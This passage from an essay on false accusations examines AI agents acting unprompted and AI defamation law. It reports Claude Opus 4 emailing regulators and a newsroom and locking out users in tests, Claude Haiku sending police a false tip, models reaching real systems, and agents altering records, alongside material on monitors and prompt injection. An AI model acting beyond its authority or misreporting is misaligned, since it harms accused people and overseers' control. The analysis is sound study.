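A platform has much less reason to act on weak evidence when it is publicly accusing accounts of belonging to a hidden campaign. Such an accusation usually can't prevent an imminent death, and the public can't compel the platform to hand over its records. If the accounts are doing harm, the platform can often remove them without saying who was behind them.

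Reporters suspected that a foreign state was running the X accounts that supported Linda Reynolds, the former Australian defence minister, but other people blamed Reynolds herself. Thomas writes that X users speculated that she had paid for the posts, and a small news outlet offered $5,000 to anyone who could prove who had paid for them. Reynolds had to publicly deny that she had. Only a handful of people seem to have seen the original posts, but hundreds of thousands saw screenshots that other users had shared, often with accusations attached.

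The posts looked automated and coordinated, which fit both theories, but posts also look that way when someone is running fake accounts to sell. It takes separate evidence to show that software wrote the posts, that one operator controlled the accounts, that someone paid the operator, and that the client was a politician or a government. The accounts' other posts counted against both theories because they supported both sides of politics and mostly argued for moderate policies.

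Thomas suggests some better signs of a state operation. One is a network that shares a government's propaganda in a coordinated way, as the Chinese campaign Spamouflage did with posts by Chinese diplomats. Another is a long, expensive campaign with a clear political aim and no obvious way to make money, such as Russia's Doppelganger. Even these signs aren't conclusive, since a government's supporters may share its posts without working for it.

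State operations are also so rare that a posting pattern much more common among them may not be enough to attribute a network to a state. If states run one in 1,000 of the coordinated networks on a platform, and a pattern is 20 times as common in state networks as in others, a network with that pattern has only about a 2% chance of being a state operation.

The platform's private records may show that 37 accounts logged in from one device, used the same recovery phone number or paid for advertising with the same card. These records can establish that one operator controlled the accounts, but they may not identify the operator's client, who may have paid through a company the platform doesn't recognize. In that case the platform should announce that it found a network under common control and say that it doesn't know who commissioned it.

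A platform needs evidence about each account before it publishes the usernames in a network. A real person may repeat a campaign's slogans because they agree with the message, and a detector that looks for similar posts could easily include that person in the network. The platform can still describe the network and leave out the accounts linked only by what they posted.

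## Should an AI agent ever accuse someone on its own initiative?

When a platform reports a user, an employee can make the final decision. But an AI agent with an email account can send an accusation before anyone knows it has found something suspicious. In May 2025, Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 did this without being asked to report anything.

### An email to the regulators

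The test appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on how it examined the model before release. Claude was working as an information management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company, with instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a simulated user's simple question, it came across evidence of fraud in the trial of a drug called Zenavex.

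Before the user could intervene, Claude emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. It alleged that executives planned to report 87 serious adverse events instead of 142, describe three patients' deaths as unrelated to the drug, and destroy the original data on 14 November. It cited an internal memo and the minutes of a board meeting.

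The email gave regulators figures, dates and documents to check, which is more than MeetingTV says it ever got from Koi. But Claude had no good reason to copy ProPublica. Regulators can demand the data and investigate confidentially, whereas a newsroom can't compel anyone to hand over records and might publish the allegation. Claude also signed the email as both "AI Assistant" and "Clinical Data Analyst" and offered to provide testimony, so a busy official could easily have mistaken the sender for an employee.

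In other tests involving serious wrongdoing, Claude locked users out of systems. It tended to do this when it had command-line access and its instructions included phrases such as "take initiative". Subtler instructions led to similar but less extreme actions.

Anthropic also compared four of its models in 414 simulated conversations each, with another AI system usually playing the user. A classifier looked for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing, and some of the differences could be due to chance. The counts are also weak evidence about ordinary use because the testers chose the scenarios and, as Anthropic notes, a model won't report wrongdoing in a scenario that doesn't contain any.

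### "Have you lost your minds?"

Many people in the technology industry were furious. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes Austin Allred, a co-founder of the coding school Gauntlet AI, who asked Anthropic's staff, in capital letters, whether they had lost their minds. A co-founder of Raindrop AI, which makes monitoring software, called the behaviour "just straight up illegal" and vowed never to give the model access to their computer.

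Anthropic says the behaviour has appeared only in tests that gave Claude extensive tools and special instructions to take initiative. This should reassure someone who uses Claude only as a chatbot more than a business, which might give an agent an email account and tell it to take initiative just to chase unpaid invoices.

The vow to keep the model off a computer also points to a practical problem. If people expect an agent to report them, careful criminals will use something else, and the agent will mostly see people who thought they had nothing to hide. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that many of the victims would be merely curious. For example, someone might ask how nuclear weapons work, which Wikipedia explains. Students as young as 12 have also built reactors as science projects.

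### A false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also send the police false information when it has found nothing suspicious. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

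At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page didn't describe a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

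The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police didn't explain why it went to spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Fortune also reports that an Anthropic model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

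Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis may change its view. If so, the tip was not whistleblowing, because the model wasn't trying to expose anything. The tip also didn't label anyone as malicious, because it didn't name or describe anyone, but it could still have led to such a label. A detective who had a description of a suspect might have believed the invented witness and started looking for people on that street who fitted the description.

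Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that cases like this had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, that was partly luck, since nothing Anthropic did kept the tip from detectives. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested, although it already knew about those cases at the time.

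The Philadelphia tip and the Zenavex email both seemed to come from a person with first-hand knowledge. An agent that contacts anyone about possible wrongdoing should say that it is software and explain how it learned each fact. Haiku couldn't have submitted its tip under that rule, because it had no facts to explain.

### The case against

The main arguments against letting a model accuse people on its own are that it often sees only part of the story and can't tell whether the evidence is genuine, and that it can't easily question the accused. Other copies of it may also make the same mistake, and it can't answer for the result. These problems come from the model's position, so they remain even though it may be better than most employees at reading a trial report.

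The gap between 142 adverse events and 87 could have an innocent explanation, such as the removal of duplicate reports. The memo and board minutes made this unlikely in Anthropic's test, but real files rarely contain such a clear admission. An employee who noticed the gap might remember a meeting about duplicates or ask a colleague, but an agent may have only the files that its operator has connected. Anthropic warns that this kind of intervention could misfire if users give the agent incomplete or misleading information. More files would help, but they would also give the agent more private material to misread or disclose.

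The Zenavex evidence was also fake. If Claude's email tool had been real, regulators would have received a detailed accusation about a trial that never took place. Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

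Someone could also plant evidence. O'Reilly points out that nobody has solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in text that it will read. A false memo might be enough to prompt an accusation. Forgeries fool people too, but an employee can compare a forged memo with what they know about its supposed author.

An agent can question some people. Claude found the Zenavex evidence during a conversation, so it could have asked the user about the memo. But it couldn't tell for sure whether the user was involved, and it had no authority to question the executives.

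Agents running the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 firms buy the same fraud-awareness exercise, which includes a realistic fake memo that one employee in 100 would think was real. If one employee at each firm opens it, about ten will be fooled. If agents running the same model open it instead, they may all recognise the exercise, or they may all miss it and send regulators 1,000 false accusations. Officials might even treat the matching reports as confirmation, although 1,000 copies of a model are closer to one witness than to 1,000. In practice the copies wouldn't behave identically, and the developer could correct them all once somebody noticed the error, which is harder to do with employees.

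Finally, investigators can interview a human whistleblower, and that person may be risking a job and a reputation. The risk silences some honest people, but it also discourages careless accusations. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Detectives who followed up the Philadelphia tip would have had nobody to call, and the company running the test didn't yet know its model had sent it.

Operators could reduce most of these problems by giving the agent more context, letting it ask questions and making an employee responsible for whatever it sends. But the agent would then be preparing a case for that employee to judge, and would no longer be accusing anyone on its own initiative.

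### When waiting could cost lives

Suppose the Zenavex fraud were real. Three people have died, thousands more may take the drug, and the board has approved the cover-up. If Claude tells the user, the user may warn the executives, and if it only stops work, someone else can finish the task. Most people would condemn a human analyst who read the memo and did nothing, so it may seem wrong to build software that wouldn't report the fraud.

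Under the cost rule, this argument is strongest when nobody else can act in time. Suppose a false accusation is as bad as letting a fraud go ahead, and a human reviewer would stop nine in ten real frauds. The agent should then be about 91% sure before it goes straight to the regulator. In an emergency with no time for review, the threshold falls to 50%. Urgency lowers the threshold by removing the alternatives, but it doesn't improve the evidence. The agent also can't simply rely on its own confidence, given how overconfident models were in Qian's tests.

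The Zenavex fraud was serious but not that urgent. According to Claude's email, the company planned to submit its results on 1 December, and the regulator would then have to review them before the drug went on sale. The immediate problem was the plan to destroy the data on 14 November. Claude could have dealt with that by saving a copy where the executives couldn't delete it, without accusing anyone.

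As an example of a real emergency, suppose an agent that schedules lorries for Harrow Freight finds that one lorry's brakes failed an inspection that morning and that a manager has ordered its driver to leave in ten minutes. The agent should warn the driver immediately. If the driver leaves anyway and nobody at the company answers, the agent should call the emergency services.

The agent only has to report that the brakes failed the inspection. Accusing the manager of knowingly endangering lives would take much more evidence, because the manager may not have seen the result, or a mechanic may have repaired the brakes since.

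Even a small chance that the brakes are bad justifies the warning, because delaying a safe lorry does little harm. Blaming the manager wouldn't make the driver any safer, so the emergency doesn't justify it, however likely the manager is to be guilty.

An exception for emergencies could still go wrong. Claude's email included a section marked "TIME SENSITIVE", and an agent that is wrong about a fraud can also be wrong about how urgent it is. Someone who plants a false memo can put a deadline in it. The operator should therefore decide in advance which dangers count as emergencies, whom the agent may contact and what it may disclose. If a user may be planning violence, the company that runs the model can have its staff consider a police referral, as OpenAI does.

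### What else the agent can do

When there is no emergency, an agent that finds signs of wrongdoing can ask the user about them, decline to continue, or pass the evidence to a named human reviewer.

Asking the user requires very little evidence. "This memo proposes leaving out 55 adverse events. Is there a reason?" is a fair question even if fraud is unlikely, and an innocent user may be able to answer it in a minute. But a guilty user can lie or delete the memo.

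Declining to continue requires more evidence, because a mistaken refusal holds up honest work. Auditors and compliance officers routinely handle suspicious documents, and an agent that stopped at each one would be useless to them. When the agent does stop, it should say why, so that an honest user can correct a misunderstanding. Refusing keeps the agent out of a fraud but does little to prevent it. Locking users out would do more to prevent it, but would also stop other people's work because of a suspicion nobody had checked.

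A human reviewer can interview people, obtain other records and take responsibility for the decision. The operator should name the reviewer before the agent starts work, and choose someone who doesn't report to the people most likely to be accused. In the Zenavex case the board had approved the fraud, so even the company's head of compliance might not have been independent enough, and an outside lawyer would have been safer. The agent should send the reviewer the original documents and any innocent explanations it hasn't ruled out. It should be selective about what it reports, because a reviewer who receives mostly false alarms will soon ignore them, as Axelsson expected of security staff.

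An agent could also help a person who has already decided to report something. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle about a safety concern. A real employee could supply missing context, choose whom to tell and answer questions afterwards, which would address several objections to an agent acting alone. But Claude still had to decide whether to side with the employee or the executive. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability, although the scenario was artificial.

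Operators can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within these limits. Anthropic's system card advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action, but it reported that subtler instructions had similar effects. In Philadelphia, Anthropic gave the model a list of forbidden actions and left out the one that mattered. Restricting the agent's tools is safer. An agent that can email only its colleagues and the chosen reviewer can't email an accusation to a newspaper, whatever its instructions.

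### Agents that watch other agents

An agent monitor is an AI system that watches people or other AI agents and flags apparent misconduct. Companies have good reason to use one, since a monitor that checked every form before submission might have caught the Philadelphia tip. But a monitor can also accuse people, and it may have as little background information as any other agent.

After the unauthorised access incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models did. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. The first scan had therefore flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every serious incident. This was fine for only selecting transcripts for further review, but treating each flag as a finding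 of wrongdoing would have been disastrous.

A clean result from a monitor does not prove innocence either. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out some tests with internet access. The larger search found all four again, but this is only modest evidence that it was thorough, since a search that catches half of all such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four.

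The same incidents show how a monitor could correctly identify an act and still blame the wrong party. The transcripts recorded a model gaining access to someone else's system, which might look like hacking. An outside company had built the tests, and someone at Anthropic may have started them. A monitor that called either of them an attacker would have mistaken a configuration error for malice.

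A monitor can often prevent harm without deciding who is to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a model's attempt to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The delay does little harm if the alarm is false, and the person who receives the alert can investigate before anyone makes an accusation.

That person should see the original records as well as the monitor's summary. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that acted against their users' wishes, including by altering records and mislabelling a transcript. One motive it considers is protecting another model. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also have the same blind spots, so its agreement with the agent is weak evidence.

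If the monitor flags a person, its alert should describe what that person did and leave the reviewer to judge the motive. The reviewer can check a statement like "This account downloaded the customer database at 2 a.m." against the logs. The employee may have been stealing the data or making a backup that was not recorded in the monitor's data.

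## Who is liable when the label is false?

An employer who announced that an employee had stolen a database, when the employee was making a backup, could be sued. So could a security company that called an innocent business a front for hackers. If an AI system drafted the accusation, the accused can't sue the system and has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Courts in the United States and Germany have begun to rule on such cases, with different results, partly because they start from different rules.

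### What the accused has to prove

Defamation is the usual claim over a statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the claimant generally must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm.

Suppose a threat intelligence company finds Harrow Freight's domain in a malicious file and writes that Harrow Freight distributes malware. That is a false statement of fact about an identifiable company. If the threat intelligence company had written only that the domain appears in the file, the statement would have been true, and Harrow Freight would have a much weaker claim even if some readers suspected worse.

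Telling one outsider is enough for publication. A blocklist entry may not count, because a firewall may act on it without any person seeing it. Harrow Freight would have stronger evidence of publication if it produced a customer who saw a warning page calling its website malicious.

The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who is suing. A private person or an ordinary business must usually show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it and published it anyway. The term does not refer to spite. Actual malice must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, the intermediate standard that the Supreme Court chose in *Addington*.

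Actual malice is especially hard to prove when an AI makes the accusation. A language model can falsely accuse someone nobody at the company has heard of, so there may be no employee who knew the accusation was false or doubted it. Negligence is easier to prove because the claimant can point to a check that the company should have made.

The final element is harm. Courts presume it in some cases, such as when the statement accuses someone of a serious crime, but a claimant that can name the customers it lost is in a much stronger position.

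### Is "malicious" a fact?

An opinion can't usually be proved false, so publishers often argue that a label was only their opinion. But a speaker can be liable for an opinion that implies false facts, according to California authority that the Delaware Superior Court cited in *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026).

The leading case on security labels began as a dispute between two sellers of anti-malware software. The Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) sets out Enigma's account, in which Malwarebytes' software did not interfere with Enigma's programs for eight years. On 5 October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its software began to quarantine two of the programs as "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued two days later. That December, it released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes'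 software, and Malwarebytes responded by blocking all of Enigma's web domains as "malicious".

Malwarebytes said the programs were scareware, which frightens users by presenting harmless files and browser cookies as problems. Enigma said Malwarebytes was retaliating because Enigma had sued one of its affiliates.

Enigma sued mainly under the Lanham Act, the federal law against false advertising, and not for defamation. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), a false advertising claimant must show a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement that deceives customers, is likely to influence what they buy, enters interstate commerce and injures the claimant. These requirements don't include fault, so a competitor may be liable for an honest mistake.

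A district judge had dismissed the case, ruling that the labels were opinions. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed about "malicious" and "threat". Judge Clifton wrote that Enigma's products either contain malicious files and threaten users' computers "or they do not". The speaker's business also mattered, because customers will reasonably take "malicious" as a finding when it comes from a company that identifies malware for a living. The majority found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

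Clifton relied on an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's five-star ratings were opinions because its publisher had chosen which criteria to count, but its "Medal of Achievement" was a factual claim because a manufacturer qualified by meeting two conditions that anyone could check.

Judge Bumatay, dissenting, thought all three labels were more like the stars. He wrote that they describe "a spectrum of digital features" with no clear cutoff. Enigma had cited a glossary from NIST, the American standards agency, to show that "threat" had a settled meaning, but Bumatay counted at least 20 definitions there. Malwarebytes' user guide said some of the "threats" it listed were not malicious.

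In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, the law professor Goldman also objects that the majority tested Malwarebytes' labels, "malicious" and "threat", against a dictionary definition of "malware". The majority reasoned that Malwarebytes' software treated detected threats as malware by default, and that Enigma's customers had understood the labels that way.

Both sides are right about some programs. Anyone can check whether a program encrypts a user's files and demands a ransom, but calling a pushy cleaning tool malicious is much more a matter of judgement. The majority's definition also requires that somebody created the software to gain unauthorised access for "some nefarious purpose". Malwarebytes could therefore be right that Enigma's programs scared people with harmless cookies and still be wrong to call them malicious. It could have written "This program reports harmless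 cookies as security problems", which would have given users more information, and it could have proved that claim by running the program.

The ruling also gives publishers a reason to be vague. Malwarebytes could quarantine a program as "potentially unwanted" without making a factual claim, although the user loses access to the program whichever label is used. A cautious publisher may decide to call everyone "suspicious", which reduces its own legal risk but leaves the accused worse off, with no specific claim to disprove.

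### Eight years without an answer

The appeal court sent the case back, and in June 2024 the district judge refused to dismiss it again. Malwarebytes now argued that its labels were part of how its product worked and not advertisements. Tushnet's *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* reports that the judge relied on Enigma's allegations that most of Malwarebytes' users had the free version and saw the labels near an "Upgrade Now" button. Malwarebytes also argued that it had published its definitions of "threat" and "malicious". This wasn't enough to get the case dismissed, because Enigma said hundreds of its users had complained about the labels and some of them believed its products were malware.

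Tushnet calls the free trial "an edge case". Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objects that the same label would stop being an advertisement once the customer paid. That change is odd, but a warning about a rival's product can work as an advertisement while a customer is deciding which to buy.

After nearly eight years, no court had decided whether the labels were false. At this stage a judge must assume the claimant's allegations are true and decide only whether they would justify a claim. The rulings also concern competitors. A researcher who accuses a stranger and has nothing to sell is probably not advertising, and MeetingTV, which makes videoconferencing software, doesn't compete with Koi in security.

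The reasoning could still extend beyond false advertising. *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that defamation also requires a false statement, so treating "malicious" as a factual claim could expose security companies to defamation suits too. *The fact/opinion divide* (Tushnet, 2023) observes that courts already seem more willing to find a checkable fact in an attack on a rival than in a boast. But a defamation claimant would have to prove fault, which Enigma did not have to do.

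### The wrong publisher

Enigma and Malwarebytes agreed that the label was Malwarebytes's, but in Germany, Google denied that an accusation on its own search page was its statement.

LG München I (2026), a judgment of the regional court in Munich, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word to anyone who types the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also named a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines.

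The overview had mixed the publishers up with other companies. Six days later, a second overview accused them of billing people for business listings and "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected the two.

The first overview also accused the publishers of often changing their names and web addresses to avoid being traced. This made the mistake harder to spot, because a reader who clicked on the article and found an unfamiliar name would already have an explanation for it. Koi's theory that MeetingTV's ordinary business was a cover had the same effect.

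Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. German courts hold a search engine responsible for the pages it lists only after somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court decided on 28 May 2026 that this protection did not cover the overviews. Google's AI had written an answer in its own words, under its own headings, with advice for victims of the supposed scam. Above all, it had made accusations that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own.

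The reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply either. A search engine can't easily investigate a stranger's website, but Google could compare its overview with the pages it was summarising. People need search results to navigate the internet, but they managed without AI summaries. The court also saw that if Google had the same protection, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the law firm had never accused them of anything and Google would have had to act only if the error was obvious.

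### "Users can check"

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a publisher is responsible for a false statement even if readers could discover the truth with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, which can't excuse a false headline by printing the correct story inside. The overview was a complete answer and contained no warning that it might be wrong. The court added that if people had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

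The argument is even weaker for a security company. Customers buy a list of dangerous domains so they don't have to investigate each one, and most couldn't do so themselves.

The court also treated opinion differently than the Ninth Circuit did. It classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion but banned it because it rested on a false connection. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm, not from anyone's convictions.

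Google had the burden of proving several of the accusations because they were so damaging. It offered customer reviews that complained about late deliveries and poor service, but the court found that anonymous complaints didn't establish the facts. The publishers had to disprove a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collection company. They offered no evidence against it, so the court didn't ban it. In American defamation cases, the claimant usually has to prove that even a serious accusation is false, at least when it concerns a matter of public interest, so a company that can't do that could lose a case there that it would win in Munich.

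The judgment is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no compensation. An injunction of this kind doesn't require fault, so the court didn't decide whether Google had been careless. It also didn't have to decide whether Google was responsible before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained.

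Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* page lists the injunction as in force. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may consider the issue through another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that a court in Hamm reached a similar result under competition law and allowed an appeal. It also reports that a Hamburg court had already applied the law on reputation to a chatbot's false claim.

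Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That goes further than the Munich judgment, which relied heavily on the fact that Google's accusations appeared in none of its sources. The court didn't decide whether a company is liable when its AI accurately repeats someone else's false accusation.

If an aggregator copies an entry from a shared list word for word, the original publisher made the claim. But if the aggregator's software turns "this domain appeared in malicious code" into "this company is malicious", the aggregator has made a new claim. Similarly, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people write, but not for what they write themselves.

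### One reader who didn't believe it

OpenAI won the best-known American case to reach a decision. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit was real but had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary anyway. Riehl soon worked out that the summary was false and never published it.

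In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had received warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and had good reason to doubt its output. Walters also hadn't shown negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. There was no actual malice, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the false statement. Walters also admitted that the statement had done him no actual harm.

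Walters had weak evidence on nearly every part of the claim, so the decision doesn't show how a stronger case would end. The judge didn't rule that a warning always protects an AI company, or that AI companies can't be negligent. If Riehl had believed the summary and cancelled a contract with Walters, the warning would have been a much less convincing defence. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a trial court.

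### Two years of letters

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he has what Walters lacked. He sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had called him a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes* summarises his complaint, in which he says the accusations reached about 2.8 million users and cited nonexistent news articles. He also says he warned Google for about two years and sent several letters demanding that it stop.

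Google argued in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who saw or believed the accusations and hadn't shown actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but thought the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

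The two decisions are consistent because Judge Cason examined the evidence and found too little, while Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations for the time being. She didn't decide whether the statements reached millions of people, whether anyone believed them or whether Google was at fault. Starbuck now has a chance to look for evidence in Google's records.

One of Starbuck's theories, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, will be hard to prove. He says the chatbot told him this. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a way of proving actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI might be able to review its own programming. The chatbot's statement is still weak evidence, because if it makes up crimes and news articles about Starbuck, as he says, it could also have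 made up a plot by Google.

### What a complaint changes

The letters could be much better evidence of what Google knew. Google's general knowledge that its models sometimes invent things doesn't show that anyone there knew a particular accusation was false. A letter that identifies the accusation and explains what is wrong with it can give somebody at the company that knowledge. If the AI then repeats the accusation, the company can't so easily say that nobody knew.

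American courts generally don't treat a bare denial as proof that the publisher had serious doubts, because guilty people also deny accusations. Harrow Freight's server records would carry more weight. If the publisher honestly believed the accusation when it published it, a later complaint doesn't establish actual malice, although ignoring the complaint may look bad.

American courts usually treat a web page as published once, on the day it appears, however long it stays online. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so each answer after a complaint may count as a new publication by a company that knew of the problem. Neither *Walters* nor the refusal to dismiss Starbuck's case settled whether it does. A threat feed that keeps sending out the same false entry could raise the same question.

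A company that receives a complaint about one false statement may not have notice of the next one. If Starbuck wrote to Google about an invented assault, Google wouldn't know that its AI would later invent a fraud. But after several complaints from the same person about different invented crimes, a careful company would look for the common cause instead of correcting each answer separately.

The Munich publishers' case shows that a company can receive a complaint without dealing with it. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and warned users not to confuse the publisher with the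 dubious business. The court still found that Google hadn't checked the text against its sources after the complaint, and it issued the injunction because the AI might repeat the old accusations.

### What a careful publisher would do

None of these courts set out rules for companies that publish automated accusations, but their reasoning suggests several precautions.

The most important step is to compare each accusation with the evidence cited for it. The Munich court expected Google to be able to do this, and a security company with a handful of suspects has far less to check. Reading the law firm's article to see whether it mentioned the publishers would have revealed Google's mistake.

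American judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an AI-assisted report has a 2% chance of wrongly naming a company, and the error would cost that company $2 million. A reviewer who catches half of such errors prevents $20,000 of expected harm per report (0.02 × 0.5 × $2 million). If the review costs $500, skipping it is very hard to defend. A court wouldn't have exact figures, but even if the $20,000 estimate were ten times too high, the review would still cost less than the harm it prevents.

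This approach also explains why a publisher may need to take more care than a chatbot company. ChatGPT answered one journalist, on a topic OpenAI couldn't anticipate. A threat intelligence company chooses whom to name, knows its customers will act on the name, and can check before it publishes. Walters lost partly because he couldn't say what OpenAI should have done, but MeetingTV can name some obvious steps, such as looking up the extension that supposedly linked it to the hackers.

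A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is a poor substitute for checking. Such a warning helped OpenAI because the only reader was already sceptical. Readers can't use it to tell which accusation is likely to be wrong, and it has no effect on software that imports a blocklist. A specific warning, such as "We found this domain in the code but have not established who controls it," is more useful and more likely to be true.

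Records of who checked the evidence can also help a publisher in court, because they may show that it was careful even though it was wrong. They could also show that it published despite a reviewer's doubts, but that isn't a good reason to avoid keeping records.

### Will researchers stop publishing?

Judge Bumatay warned that the *Enigma* ruling "sends a chilling message to cybersecurity companies". Goldman, who has developed this argument in the most detail, says a vendor that faces years of litigation over a label will approve doubtful software, especially if its maker can claim to be a competitor. Scareware makers can easily make that claim because they often sell what looks like security software. In 2024, Goldman predicted that most vendors would never again flag another security company's product, even when users needed the warning.

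Goldman offers no data on what vendors have done since, but they do have an incentive to withhold correct labels. Suppose a correct label is worth $40,000 to a vendor in customer loyalty, but there is a 1% chance that the program's maker will sue and the case will cost $5 million to defend. The expected legal cost is $50,000, so the vendor loses $10,000 on average by publishing the label. Fear of litigation can therefore suppress a true accusation, just as fear of government retaliation can.

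Damages for false accusations give the vendor a reason to consider the harm to strangers, and the vendor can reduce the risk of that harm by checking its accusations. Some silence is also desirable, since a publisher that can't find evidence that would stand up in court may be right to drop the accusation.

The best response is therefore to make true accusations cheaper to defend in court. Goldman argues that Section 230 was supposed to do this by protecting vendors' decisions about what to block. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the protection doesn't cover blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus", which lets a rival avoid early dismissal by alleging a bad motive. But without any exception, a vendor could knowingly call a competitor's harmless product malicious and not be liable. Many American states let defendants ask a court to dismiss weak lawsuits over speech early, and some make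 the losing claimant pay the defendant's legal costs. These laws protect a publisher that already has good evidence much better than one that has to look for it after being sued.

Courts could also separate correction from compensation, as the Munich court did when it ordered Google to stop making the false accusations. A researcher would have less to fear from such an order than from a claim for millions, and the order would often give the accused what it needs most, an end to the accusation. The First Amendment makes American courts much more reluctant to forbid speech. A publisher there can still correct a mistake without an order, and has good reason to do it quickly, since each further customer the accused loses because of the false label may add to the damages.

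## What hearing should the accused get, and when?

A court can order a publisher to withdraw a false accusation, but by then many of the accused's customers may have read it. An answer from the accused before publication could prevent the mistake. Koi took 44 days to withdraw its claim about MeetingTV's domain, and an email asking why the domain was in the code might have settled the matter in two days. Due process is the notice, reasons, hearing and review that a decision-maker owes a party before or after deciding against it. The hearing can sometimes be an exchange of letters instead of a courtroom proceeding.

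### What a hearing is worth

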